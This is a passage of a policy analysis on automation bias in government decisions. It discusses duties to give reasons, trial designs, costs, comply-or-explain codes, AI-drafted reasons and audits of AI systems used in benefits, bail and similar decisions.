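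Designers more often favor showing people an explanation of the recommendation, but this is less effective. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance. The European Data Protection Supervisor's example of clinicians misled by simple explanations is consistent with this. If officers are to give reasons, it may be better for them to look at the evidence before reading the system's reasons.

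In the strictest version, which the European Data Protection Supervisor suggested for non-urgent tasks, the official records a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation. This makes the official think and lets researchers count how often bad advice changes a good decision.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this method to compare participants from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw a recommendation from a decision aid and could then change their answer. The researchers counted switches to a wrong recommendation as automation bias. These switches were uncommon, at 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Because everyone answered before seeing the advice, the study cannot show how much worse they would have done if the advice had come first. It also could not detect omission errors.

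Software can also use a person's provisional decision to determine whether to give advice. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), participants made a prediction, and a program showed them the algorithm's assessment only when it was likely to be better than theirs. They made more accurate predictions than people who received advice every time. They also responded more strongly to the advice they received, while people who always received advice often failed to notice when it was useful.

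In a benefits office, the officer might enter "grant" and see a recommendation only if the system had good grounds for a different decision. Officers would then have far fewer recommendations to give reasons about, and would have a specific disagreement to address. But the system would need to predict both its own accuracy and the officer's. If it had no record of the doctor's letter, it might recommend a different decision with high confidence when the officer was right.

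The same study warns that people can absorb an algorithm's biases through repeated exposure. This makes an official's provisional decision less independent of the system. After two years of watching the system refuse claimants who can walk 200 metres, an officer may enter "refuse" for them before the system has produced anything. The file would show that the officer and the system agreed, although the officer had learned the system's pattern. Offices could look for this by occasionally comparing the decisions of long-serving officers with those of new ones, who have had less exposure to the system.

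### What participants have to lose

Experiments may exaggerate how inattentive officials are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who were paid by the task and had no stake in the answers. Where experts did tasks that matched their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. Benefits officers know the benefit rules and sometimes meet the people affected, so they may check more carefully than online workers do.

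The same experiments probably understate how much officials fear being blamed for overriding a recommendation. A student who rejects good advice from a chatbot does not face an auditor, and even participants who must justify their choices do not risk their jobs. Nearly all this evidence therefore concerns people who follow a recommendation without checking the case, and little of it concerns officials who check, see reason to disagree, and follow it anyway out of fear.

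In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran two survey experiments on how people assign blame to a judge who has received algorithmic advice. Such surveys can test whether an official's fear of public criticism is realistic, but they do not put anyone in the official's position. A benefits officer is also more likely to worry about a line manager than about public opinion. The bail studies are better evidence on what officials do when their own careers are at risk, but they did not vary the duty to give reasons.

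### A trial that could tell fear from inattention

A benefits agency could run the missing experiment in its own offices, varying the duty to give reasons separately from the consequences of overriding an AI recommendation.

Some teams of officers would have to give reasons only for overriding recommendations, and others for both following and overriding them. Half the teams in each group would work under the usual consequences. For the other half, overrides would not count in performance reviews, and supervisors could not see who had made them. Reviewers outside the team would read the same share of reasons for following and for overriding. The agency should assign whole teams at random, because officers talk to one another and a supervisor would find it hard to apply different rules within one team.

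The researchers would need to know which recommendations were wrong. They could mix test claims with known answers into the normal queue, which would avoid harming real claimants. Experienced staff could also decide a sample of real claims without seeing the recommendation, and the agency would correct any mistakes they found.

To separate fear from inattention, the researchers would also need to know what the officers believed. On a random sample of claims, the software could prompt each officer for a confidential opinion just after showing the recommendation and before the official decision. Asking before the recommendation would miss cases in which the advice changed the officer's mind, while asking after the decision might lead the officer to defend it. An outside research team would have to hold the answers, because frightened officers would not admit that they disagreed with a recommendation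 if their managers could read what they wrote.

The table uses invented figures for the four groups, each of which receives 100 wrong recommendations to refuse. In this example, a symmetric duty raises the number of errors that officers notice from 50 to 80. Officers who notice an error still follow the recommendation 40% of the time without protection and 10% of the time with it. The table leaves out the smaller effect of making the paperwork equal.

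| Duty and consequences | Officer believed the refusal was right | Officer disagreed but refused anyway | Total wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override-only duty, usual consequences | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Symmetric duty, usual consequences | 20 | 32 | 52 |
| Override-only duty, protection | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Symmetric duty, protection | 20 | 8 | 28 |

With these figures, the symmetric duty prevents 18 wrong refusals but raises the number that officers make against their own judgement from 20 to 32, because officers who look more carefully see more errors, including some they are afraid to correct. A trial that counted only total refusals would not show this increase. The agency might then conclude that the duty had worked as well as it could, when protection would have prevented another 24 mistakes.

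If inattention were the whole problem, protection would make little difference, and officers' confidential opinions would match their decisions. If the problem were only fear, officers would already disagree privately with most wrong recommendations, and requiring written reasons would do little unless the office also changed the consequences. Records of whether officers opened the doctor's letter would be a useful further check, although an officer can open a letter without reading it.

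The trial would need about 360 wrong recommendations in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60% in the share that officers follow. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, each group would need about 3,600 real claims, for a total of more than 14,000. Using test claims would reduce the number considerably, since 36 officers given ten wrong recommendations each would supply the 360 for one group. Decisions by the same officer or team tend to be similar, so the researchers should plan for more than this minimum.

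Protection is the hardest part to test because it works only if officers believe in it. Someone who saw a colleague disciplined for an override two years ago may not trust a promise that lasts six months. Researchers could ask officers whether they trust the promise, and the trial should run long enough for some of them to override the system, turn out to be wrong and suffer no consequences.

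## Cost, formulaic reasons and reasons written by AI

Even if a trial showed that a duty to give reasons worked, an office would still have to decide whether it had the resources for one. Critics can object that reasons take time to write, that officials will fill them with stock phrases, and that an AI system can now write those phrases for them. These problems are connected because most ways of reducing the work of giving reasons also make the reasons less informative.

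### What the duty would cost

Suppose a hypothetical benefits office makes 100,000 decisions a year, its officers follow the AI recommendation in 95% of them, and each statement of reasons takes ten minutes. Assume also that a full-time officer works 1,650 hours a year.

| Rule | Statements a year | Hours | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override-only duty | 5,000 | 833 | 0.5 |
| Symmetric duty | 100,000 | 16,667 | 10 |
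| Reasons for every override and a random 5% of followed recommendations | 9,750 | 1,625 | 1 |

The symmetric duty takes twenty times as much time as the override-only duty, and officers spend all the extra time on cases where they agreed with the system. If the system had cut the average decision from an hour to half an hour, it would have saved 50,000 hours, and the symmetric duty would use up a third of the hours saved.

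Ten minutes is the most doubtful of these assumptions. The students in the experiment by Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec typically spent about five minutes on eight decisions, including the reasons. At that speed, 95,000 statements would take about 1,000 hours, but many of the students' reasons were poor. The duty would also cost less wherever the law already requires a refusal letter that gives reasons, since the officer would only have to add why they accepted the recommendation.

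Whether the time is well spent depends on how much a mistake costs. Suppose 3,000 of the 95,000 followed recommendations are wrong, and writing reasons leads officers to catch 1,000 of them. The extra 15,833 hours then come to about 16 hours per mistake caught, or about £400 if an officer's time costs £25 an hour. That expense is justified for a disability claim worth thousands of pounds a year, but not for a parking permit.

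A calculation for one duty also leaves out the duties that already exist. Caputo calls the accumulated burden of procedure a "scrutability tax". His example is the EPA's recent revision of its limit on fine particles, where changing one number took three years. The agency had to process 700,000 comments, and it introduced the rule with a 200-page preamble, although the statute requires only a "concise general" statement of the rule's basis and purpose.

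In Caputo's account, the requirements on agencies accumulated without anyone planning it. Each is defensible by itself, but each also gives well-resourced opponents another ground for attacking a decision in court. Agencies respond by over-documenting what they considered and by writing for the judge instead of the public. Removing a requirement is hard because some group has learned to use it.

A benefits office faces less of this pressure, since few claimants can afford to sue. But it has auditors and lawyers of its own. If a tribunal criticises one refusal for not mentioning the claimant's medication, the lawyers may add a sentence about medication to the template for every refusal, and nobody will have much reason to remove it. After several years of such additions, the statement could take twenty minutes and be harder for a claimant to understand.

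### Rubber stamps

In *Rubber Stamps* (2025), the law professor Adam Samaha defends rubber-stamping, which he describes as following another actor's views "without serious second thought" while holding the formal authority to decide. He calls the case against the practice "surprisingly limited" in the abstract, which is reprinted in Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*.

His defence is mostly about limited time. An official with authority over thousands of decisions cannot think hard about all of them, and time spent on trivial ones leaves less for the rest. Daniel Walters, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2026, explains that rubber stamps can be a rational way to oversee low-priority decisions, or the predictable result of giving someone more authority than they have time to exercise. A manager who approves 300 routine inflation increases without opening the files is probably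 doing the right thing.

Walters is less convinced that a rubber stamp is better than giving formal authority to whoever does the work. A thoughtless signature adds a step without improving the decision, and it hides who decided. If the benefits officer contributes nothing, it would be more honest to call the refusal automated. In Europe, that could also give the claimant the rights that apply only when a decision involves no meaningful human involvement.

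Samaha's defence therefore applies much better to the clerk's arithmetic than to the disability claim, where the officer has a doctor's letter that was not factored into the system's recommendation.

Where rubber-stamping does matter, he thinks cheap remedies such as personal sign-offs and waiting periods have limited effects, which fits the finding that extra clicks did not make students more critical. He thinks "thoughtfulness audits" and live explanations work better but cost the most. In a passage that Pasquale quotes, Samaha also has doubts about the audits, because rubber-stamping is hard to define and harder to verify, even random audits cost something, and the people who could impose them do not always want them. Claimants, for example, would like an audit of hasty refusals, but the managers who could order one are judged on the backlog.

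Verifying an officer's reasons may be easier than it looks, because an auditor can check whether the doctor's letter supports what the officer wrote about it without knowing what the officer was thinking. The officer's thinking is hard to infer, since a refusal that took two minutes might be careless or might be an easy case for an experienced officer. It also matters less to the claimant than whether the letter supports the stated reasons.

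### Comply or explain

Companies have worked under something close to an override-only duty for more than thirty years. The UK Corporate Governance Code contains detailed provisions on matters such as the independence of a company's chair. A company can either follow a provision or depart from it and explain why. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which publishes the code, says that a well-explained departure can be better governance than compliance.

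Companies have been reluctant to depart from the code, even though they may explain their departures. FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2021) examined a random sample of 100 companies and found that too many strove to declare strict compliance, which led to boilerplate. A 2026 edition of the FRC's guidance still describes a "compliance exercise" from which companies feel they cannot depart. In the accompanying announcement, FRC (2026) blames a culture in which companies, investors and advisers are all suspicious of departures. Companies therefore declare full compliance even where a different arrangement would serve their shareholders better, which shows that defensive deference can occur without AI.

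The FRC also found several companies that reported full compliance despite clearly departing from at least one provision. Polish counsellors did something similar when they chose answers to produce the profile they wanted.

FRC (2025) reviewed 100 companies' reports and found that explanations for departing from its code were increasingly clear and specific, which makes the departures easier to assess. This suggests that a regulator can improve the wording of explanations by reading a sample every year and publishing what it finds, though the FRC is judging the success of its own code. The finding also concerns only companies that explained a departure, so it is no evidence about those that complied because complying was safer.

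Two examples from the guidance show the difference between a formulaic reason and a useful one. One company had a chair who was not independent when appointed, and justified this by reporting that the other directors thought the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively". Rolls-Royce had to explain why Irene Dorner was to chair its pay committee after five months as a member when, under the code, a chair should have served for twelve. It pointed out that she had attended six of the committee's meetings, spent four years on the audit committee and once run human resources for a workforce of 55,000. A sceptical shareholder could check those facts and argue about whether they were enough.

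South Africa went further and required explanations from companies that followed its code. Under King III, the country's third governance code, companies had to "apply or explain". A facilitator for the Institute of Directors in South Africa (IoDSA) told IT-Online, a South African news site, that this had allowed a tick-box approach. King IV, which took effect in 2017, changed the rule to "apply and explain", so every company had to describe how it put the principles into practice.

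Theo Botha, who runs a proxy advisory service in Johannesburg, complained in Board Agenda (2019) that companies were publishing so many repetitive reports that analysts feared missing something important and settled for the headline claims. King IV had replaced 75 principles with 17, which Botha thought were too bland for any company to fail. One principle was that the board should "lead ethically and effectively". He wanted to go back to "apply or explain", which at least made departures easy to find.

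Botha gave no figures, but the IoDSA's chief executive later conceded much of the point, telling IT-Online that reporting under King IV often came across as boilerplate and too general. This is the best real-world evidence that a duty to explain following a recommendation can fail. But it may have failed because companies had to explain something as broad as how they lead ethically, which invites general statements about values. An officer asked why they accepted the finding that a claimant can walk 200 metres has a much narrower question to answer.

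The next version of the code, King V, is meant to fix this. It came out in October 2025 and keeps the "apply and explain" label, according to Webber Wentzel's *King V launched in South Africa*. IoDSA's *King V Disclosure Framework* (2025) requires companies to list the recommended practices they have not adopted, explain why, and describe what they do instead. All companies must also answer set questions, even if they have adopted every recommended practice.

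Some of those questions ask for facts, such as attendance at board meetings or the chief executive's notice period. Many, including one on human oversight of automated technologies, ask only "whether the governing body is satisfied" about something, and a board can answer yes without explaining why. The code applies to financial years starting from January 2026, so most companies will publish their first answers in 2027, and it is too early to tell whether set questions produce better answers.

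### Reasons drafted by AI

An AI system could save most of the time that a symmetric duty takes. If it drafted every statement and the officer spent one minute checking each, the total would fall from 16,667 hours to 1,667. But the effort of writing was part of the evidence that somebody had thought about the claim. Samaha warns that automating reason-writing makes rubber-stamping "easier to hide and harder to stop".

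Pasquale's objection would apply even if the drafts were always accurate. He sees accountability as giving an account of why the state acted as it did. He thinks a legal decision should transmit information and also reflect the decision-maker's intellectual and emotional engagement with the case, including some appreciation of who is making the arguments. In his view a language model only predicts words, so an official who signs its draft is in effect telling the claimant that a person considered the claim when nobody did.

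He makes an exception for simple cases with low stakes, such as a ticket for a driver caught on camera running a red light, or an online application for a fishing licence. Even then, those affected should have a reasonable opportunity to appeal to a person. If ministers have too many serious cases to consider properly, he thinks the answer may be to appoint more ministers, or to pass a law that spreads the work among more people. For the benefits office, that would mean finding the ten extra staff.

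The disagreement is partly about what reasons are for. A claimant who wants to appeal may care more that the letter is accurate and specific than about who drafted it. Caputo thinks language models can already explain a refusal from the case record and the legal criteria, which would help claimants spot the agency's mistakes. He would want safeguards to ensure that the explanation gives the actual reasons and is not designed to discourage appeals. But whatever one thinks of Pasquale's view of language models, he is right that a good letter cannot replace an official who might have noticed something unusual about the claim before refusing it.

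In 2025, unchecked use of AI by staff led to errors in rulings by two American federal judges. In Mississippi, a law clerk to Judge Henry Wingate used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft an order in a case brought by a teachers' federation. In New Jersey, an intern for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT for legal research on an opinion in a securities case. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that the Mississippi order referred to parties, allegations and declarations that did not exist, and that the New Jersey opinion misstated the outcomes of cases and contained fake quotes.

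In letters to the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) and Neals (2025) each explained that an early draft had gone onto the public docket without the several levels of review the judge normally required. Wingate called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight". The letters also share several nearly identical sentences about the review process. This may only reflect common legal advice, and standard wording can still be true.

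The defendants' lawyers reported the errors in both cases. Wingate replaced his order after three days, but the New Jersey lawyers' letter came more than three weeks after the opinion. A benefits claimant with no lawyer could take much longer to notice an invented fact, or might assume that the office knew something they didn't.

The intern had broken Neals's rule against using generative AI for research or drafting, so Neals put the rule in writing and strengthened his review process. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently and attach a printed copy of each case it cites. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors said courts would gain more by embracing the technology. Interim guidance for the federal courts allows staff to experiment with it and suggests that they consider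 whether to disclose its use, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

Wingate's printouts are the more useful idea for a benefits office. A clerk cannot print a case that does not exist, so the attachment is better evidence of checking than a signature. An officer could similarly attach the page of the doctor's letter that a reason relies on. This would expose invented evidence, but it would not reveal that the officer or the AI had misread a real letter.

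An AI-drafted reason that an official checks may be no worse than one the official writes alone. Suppose AI drafts contain a factual error in 9 cases out of 100, the rate of inaccurate summaries in the Home Office's asylum pilot, and officers writing alone make errors in 6. Using the drafts then results in fewer errors if officers catch more than a third of the errors in them. A careful officer should catch that many, but one who spends ten seconds on each draft probably won't. A draft may also mention evidence that a tired officer would have left out.

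AI-drafted reasons compare less well in their effect on the officer's own thinking. An officer checking a draft can approve it because it sounds right, without having to find a reason as they would if they wrote it themselves. If the system that recommended refusal also drafts the reasons, the officer sees a fluent case for refusing before forming any view of the claim. Nevada's drafting tool works in roughly this order. It would be better for the officer to read the file, enter a decision and name the evidence that settled it before the software turns this into a letter. The software should do this for grants as well as refusals, or overriding a recommendation will again be harder than following it.

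### Fewer reasons, and someone to read them

Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will 2026: *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools with minimal privileges to do the work and report back, under continuous monitoring.

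Rojas was talking about AI agents on computer networks, not decisions about people's benefits, and an adviser from US Customs and Border Protection at the same event favoured keeping humans in the loop. But Rojas's complaint about resources would apply to any office that has lost staff. If such an office imposed a symmetric duty on every decision, its officers would almost certainly write formulaic reasons, because they would have no time for anything else. The office would do better to require fewer reasons and take them seriously.

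The office could start by limiting the duty to high-stakes decisions. Suppose that 20,000 of the 95,000 followed recommendations are to refuse or cut a benefit. Requiring reasons for those and for all 5,000 overrides would take 4,167 hours, or about two and a half full-time staff. Reasons for followed recommendations would then go to the people with something to appeal. But this approach leaves out wrongly granted claims. A food inspection office would have to draw the line differently, because the dangerous mistake there is to skip a visit.

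Specific questions can reduce the time further. The software could replace the blank box with a question such as "Which document most favours the claimant, and why did it not change the result?" For an override, the question could be which of the system's findings was wrong or incomplete. If each answer takes three minutes, the 25,000 statements take 1,250 hours. Standard questions can easily lead to formulaic answers, as King V's questions about whether the board is "satisfied" show, so the questions should require a fact or a reference to the file.

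Random sampling suits lower-stakes decisions, but if officers must explain every override and only a random 5% of followed recommendations, overriding still nearly always means more work. In the earlier model of the official's choice, an officer under an override-only duty overrode only when more than 90% sure that the system was wrong. Sampling 5% of followed recommendations would lower that threshold to 89.5%. Sampling overrides at the same rate would lower it to 80% and take 833 hours in total, the same as the override-only duty. However, the office would lose most of its explanations of overrides, which help it find faults in the system.

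The timing of the sampling matters too. If the software marks a claim for explanation when the officer opens it, the officer can take more care with that claim than with the next nineteen, and the sample will make the office look better than it is. If the officer learns only after deciding that an explanation may be required, the officer may simply defend the decision, as the accountability experiments suggest. The office could instead warn officers beforehand that it may select any decision, and make the selection on the day of the decision. An officer who follows 1,900 recommendations a year would have to explain about 95 of them, or roughly two a week, which is often enough to keep the possibility in mind.

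Sampling cannot replace giving claimants reasons, though. A claimant whose refused claim falls outside the sample still needs to know what to dispute, so refusals of important benefits should always require reasons.

Finally, reviewers have to read a sample of the statements. If a reviewer takes 15 minutes to compare each statement with the file, reading 5% of the 25,000 takes about 313 hours. Together with the officers' 1,250 hours, that is still less than one full-time post. The reviewers should not treat an override as a bad sign. The FRC now spends much of its effort persuading investors not to treat departures from its code as a bad sign.

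Reading 5% of the files would do little to deter officers from refusing defensively. In the earlier example, it would raise the share of wrong refusals that are discovered from 20% to only 24%. It would be more useful for finding bad questions, repeated errors and officers who need help.

The office could also use a few of Samaha's live explanations, in which a reviewer asks an officer about a decision in person. Five hundred 15-minute conversations would take 250 hours of staff time, counting both the reviewer and the officer. An officer who had only approved the system's draft would struggle to explain what the doctor's letter said.

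## Checking the system instead of each decision

A duty to give reasons makes the officer justify each decision, even though the officer did not choose the AI system, cannot test it and sees only one claim at a time. Some scholars think the agency should do most of the justifying, because it can compare thousands of decisions and change or drop the system.

### Approval before use

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green surveyed 41 policy documents, including laws, bills and guidance. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed officials' discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches works. An agency can get around the first by having someone click "approve". The other two depend on officials recognising bad recommendations, which people did poorly in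 most of the research he reviewed. Police in London, for example, judged about three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were.

Green also thinks these policies make bad systems easier to adopt, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person overseeing the system. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks that if a system needs frequent overrides to be safe, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

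He cites a study that does not support his argument, in which staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the tool's errors. He also accepts that better training and design could improve oversight somewhat, and wants researchers to test written justifications for overrides.

His alternative has two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report on whether it should use the algorithm. He would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous tests. A reliable algorithm can make most decisions that need little discretion, such as a clerk's arithmetic. People should make decisions that need a lot of discretion, and a reliable algorithm should help them only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

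The report must also contain evidence that officials can oversee the system as the agency plans. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and monitoring after launch. None of the policies he surveyed required such experiments before deployment. The EU AI Act's impact assessments will require a description of human oversight, but not proof that it works.

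In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and must approve the algorithm before the agency can use it. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology, and the council decides after a published report and a public meeting. In a review like this, people could have questioned Kentucky's cut-off for recommending release.

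The laboratory tests are a weaker part of the plan because participants don't risk their careers. An oversight design could pass the tests and still fail in an office where the supervisor dislikes overrides. Few governments seem close to adopting the plan. In *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists complains that too many American state leaders work out how to use AI before deciding whether to use it.

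### A file on the system

Caputo proposes that American courts check whether agencies have tested their AI systems properly. An agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each system it uses to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would record the system's purpose, data, error rates for different groups, known weaknesses, any changes made to it, and who is responsible for it. It would also record whether the officials who review the system's output use their discretion in practice. If an update substantially changed the results, for example by raising the refusal rate from 30% to 38%, the agency would have to announce and explain the change.

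Under what Caputo calls "deference to audit", a court would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had met specified audit standards and obtained independent verification. A claimant could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as a high error rate for conditions that come and go. The judge would need to determine whether the agency had tested the model properly, but would not need to understand the model itself.

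Nobody has tried this legal design. The main danger is that dossiers become as formulaic as officials' reasons. The consequences would be worse, because a lax audit would make it harder for every claimant to challenge the system. Caputo recognises that an agency's own auditors may share its blind spots, and would add outside auditors such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. These outside auditors would need more technical staff.

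### Testing as part of due process

Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, argue that the US Constitution already implies a duty to test AI systems that affect benefits. Under the *Mathews* test, courts consider how likely a procedure is to take a benefit away by mistake, which an agency cannot say if it has never measured its error rate. Ho and colleagues concede that no existing law states such a duty explicitly.

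They also doubt that lawsuits lead to better systems. Michigan's automated fraud detection accused nearly 40,000 people, with an error rate of 93%. The federal case shrank to four plaintiffs and focused largely on the wording of notices. A state court found a violation of due process, but neither case dealt much with how the agency could have designed a better system.

Their best evidence that government can test people and software together comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. In the 1970s, GAO auditors tested its telephone help line and found that 87% of answers were correct. The IRS later built its own testing programme, and in 2023 it reported that about 90% of its answers on tax law were accurate. In 1989 it tried software that guided staff through the questions to ask callers. Early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy, but GAO noted that the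 IRS had not checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused to keep funding the experiment without further testing. But answers about tax law are easier to mark than disability decisions.

Without regular testing, an agency can miss its system's errors. During the pandemic, Wisconsin used AI to clear a backlog of unemployment claims. An official later said that it "made no mistakes", but state auditors projected weekly error rates of 5.5% to 26.8% and found that the agency had relied on its initial tests. Even in its worst week, the AI may have done no worse than people, since 29% to 33% of their decisions are found to have faults under a federal quality measure. That measure also counts problems such as inadequate explanations, so the figures are not directly comparable.

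Ho and colleagues want agencies to measure how well people do the job before judging the AI. They warn that requiring exhaustive tests only for AI would keep bad manual systems in place, so they favor matching the testing to the risk and making small pilots easy to run.

### Deciding some cases without the AI

When an agency adopts an AI tool, the most informative check is to send a random set of cases through ordinary human review without it. Engstrom and Ho (2020) call this "prospective benchmarking" in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*. Because the cases are assigned at random, the agency can attribute any large difference in results to the tool.

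Suppose the benefits office decides 1,000 claims with its system and 1,000 without. Experienced staff then decide all 2,000 again, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision, and the office treats their answers as correct. These figures are invented:

| | With the system | Without the system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in all 1,000 claims | 50 | 80 |
| Wrong decisions in the 100 claims about conditions that come and go | 20 | 8 |

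The system improves decisions overall but makes them worse for claimants like the one with the doctor's letter. Even honest written reasons could not show this, because no officer knows what they would have decided without the recommendation.

Under this check, the claims decided without the system lose any benefit it brings, and the second decisions would take 2,000 hours at an hour each, or a little more than one full-time post. In a version that takes less work, which Martin and colleagues call "human alongside the loop", staff regularly check a random sample of the AI's outputs. This also keeps staff in practice, but it doesn't show how the recommendations change officers' decisions.

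Engstrom and Ho warn that officials with heavy caseloads will be tempted to approve the system's predictions quickly. Their decisions would then become more consistent, which could look like an improvement. Cases decided without the system help show whether the decisions have also become more accurate.

### Comparing errors when officials follow and override

An office can also take a sample of followed recommendations and a sample of overridden ones, and have experienced staff decide both again. Suppose the office that makes 100,000 decisions a year gets these results:

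| | Decisions in the year | Wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 95,000 | 30 of 950 | 3,000 |
| Overridden | 5,000 | 200 of 500 | 2,000 |

When the only choices are to grant or refuse, an override is right whenever the recommendation was wrong, so overrides reduce errors as long as more than half of them are right. If 40% of 5,000 overrides were wrong, a manager who banned overrides would correct 2,000 decisions but make 3,000 others wrong. The ban would therefore be a mistake if wrong refusals and wrong grants do equal harm.

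The figures also show that the system gave about 6,000 wrong recommendations and that officers caught half of them. Neither the override rate nor the written reasons would reveal this. Most of the wrong decisions came from following recommendations, which officers don't have to explain if the duty covers only overrides.

This comparison is harder in bail cases. Let Y\* be 1 if a defendant would miss court after release and 0 if not, and let Z be 1 if the judge releases the defendant and 0 if not. The court's records contain only Y = Z × Y\*, which is 0 for every detained defendant, whatever they would have done if released. Tax audits and food inspections have a similar problem, because nobody sees what a skipped audit or inspection would have found.

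*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines what statisticians can still learn from such records. Exact estimates require further assumptions, such as that detained people, if released, would behave like released people who look the same on paper. This assumption is doubtful if judges notice things in court that nobody records. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, Angelova and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, but only in one American city.

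A comparison group can also correct a misleading impression from override rates. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the scoring tool that New Jersey uses. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, which suggests independent judgment, but their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool.

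### Fast approvals and changes in behaviour

Looking for implausibly fast approvals, as Caputo suggests, takes much less work, because software can do it for every case and nobody has to know the right answer. If a doctor's letter takes two minutes to read and the officer refuses the claim after 40 seconds, the officer has not read it properly. A longer time proves little, because the officer may have been doing something else.

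Comparing groups of files is fairer to experienced officers than judging them by speed alone, since they may be quick for good reasons. If officers typically spend three minutes on claims with a medical letter and the same time on similar claims without one, they are probably not reading the letters. Once officers learn about the check, they can leave files open for longer, so it is best used to decide where to look more closely.

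None of these checks reliably detects officers who follow recommendations for fear of blame, because those officers read the letter and may take longer than anyone else. But comparing decisions as the risk of blame changes can reveal them. Angelova and colleagues detected judges' sensitivity to public scrutiny by looking at their decisions just before an election, though no judge would have written down the election as a reason. A benefits office could similarly check whether officers follow more "refuse" recommendations in the weeks before performance reviews, or after a colleague gets into trouble for an override. If they do, and the claims have not changed, the office has evidence of defensive deference without needing anyone to admit it.

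### Protecting officers who override

Detecting defensive deference does not make overriding any safer for officers. An office could protect officers from blame when they override for good reasons, as under Łaszewska-Hellrigel's "protected deviation". Green argues in a related footnote that operators' accountability should depend partly on whether people could reasonably be expected to oversee the system. But Green's proposal mainly reduces blame for failing to catch the system's mistakes, so by itself it could make following even safer compared with overriding.

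Some existing practices come close to protecting officials. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, advised that staff "should be encouraged" to override its scores where appropriate, but encouragement doesn't help an officer whose override goes wrong. Legal immunity is stronger. The supervisors in the federal Michigan case had qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violate clearly established law. American judges are generally immune from damages for their rulings, whether or not they follow a recommendation. But judges still respond to elections, and immunity from lawsuits doesn't protect them from voters or newspapers. Albright's results suggest that judges in Kentucky wanted protection from blame. A benefits officer would need protection in performance reviews, promotion and discipline.

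The office could make this protection conditional, so that an override would not count against an officer who named, at the time, the evidence the system had missed or misread. A reviewer would judge whether that reason was sensible without knowing how the case turned out.

In the earlier model of the official's choice, this could reduce the blame for a wrong override from 8 to 2 if the officer had good evidence, but leave it at 8 if the officer had only a hunch. If both choices required equal paperwork and the blame for wrongly following was 2, an officer with a convincing doctor's letter would override when more than 50% sure that the system was wrong, while an officer with only a hunch would still need to be more than 80% sure. This is safer than protecting every override, because officials are often overconfident.

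Audits could make officers more willing to trust the promise. An officer whose overrides were right in 35 of 50 sampled cases has a good defence if a later override turns out to be wrong. But if managers use the same figures to rank staff, officers will avoid overriding in difficult cases.

### Decisions that audits cannot judge

All of these checks need many similar decisions, and the error comparisons also need a way to tell which decisions were right. Benefits claims mostly meet both conditions, although experienced staff may misunderstand a rule in the same way the officers do. Bail cases are also common, but many of their outcomes can't be observed. Poland's job centres had plenty of cases, but there was no right answer for a person's "employment potential".

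The minister's decision to sell part of the gas reserve meets neither condition. If the system estimates a 3% risk of rationing and rationing follows, the estimate may still have been right. To tell whether the true risk was 6%, an auditor would need records of roughly 300 comparable winters. Auditors can check the system's weekly price forecasts, but not whether the risk was worth taking, so the minister still has to give reasons for taking it.

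Audits also don't explain a decision to the person it affects. If the benefits office tells a claimant that 97% of the recommendations it followed were right, the claimant still has nothing to dispute. The mistakes an audit reveals may not be corrected either. The audit in the example above found 30 people with wrong decisions and implied that there were about 2,970 more in files nobody had reopened.

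### Combining audits and reasons

Written reasons can help the office find those other mistakes, just as they help it trace a repeated error after a few successful appeals. Audits can also show where written reasons are worth the effort. Once an audit shows that the system does badly on conditions that come and go, the office could require officers to justify following a recommendation to refuse those claims until the vendor fixes the fault. For parking permits, where errors do little harm and are easy to correct, regular audits and a short explanation of each refusal may be enough. Disability claims need both audits and fuller reasons, because the office can learn from thousands of similar cases and each claimant needs an explanation of the decision in their own case.

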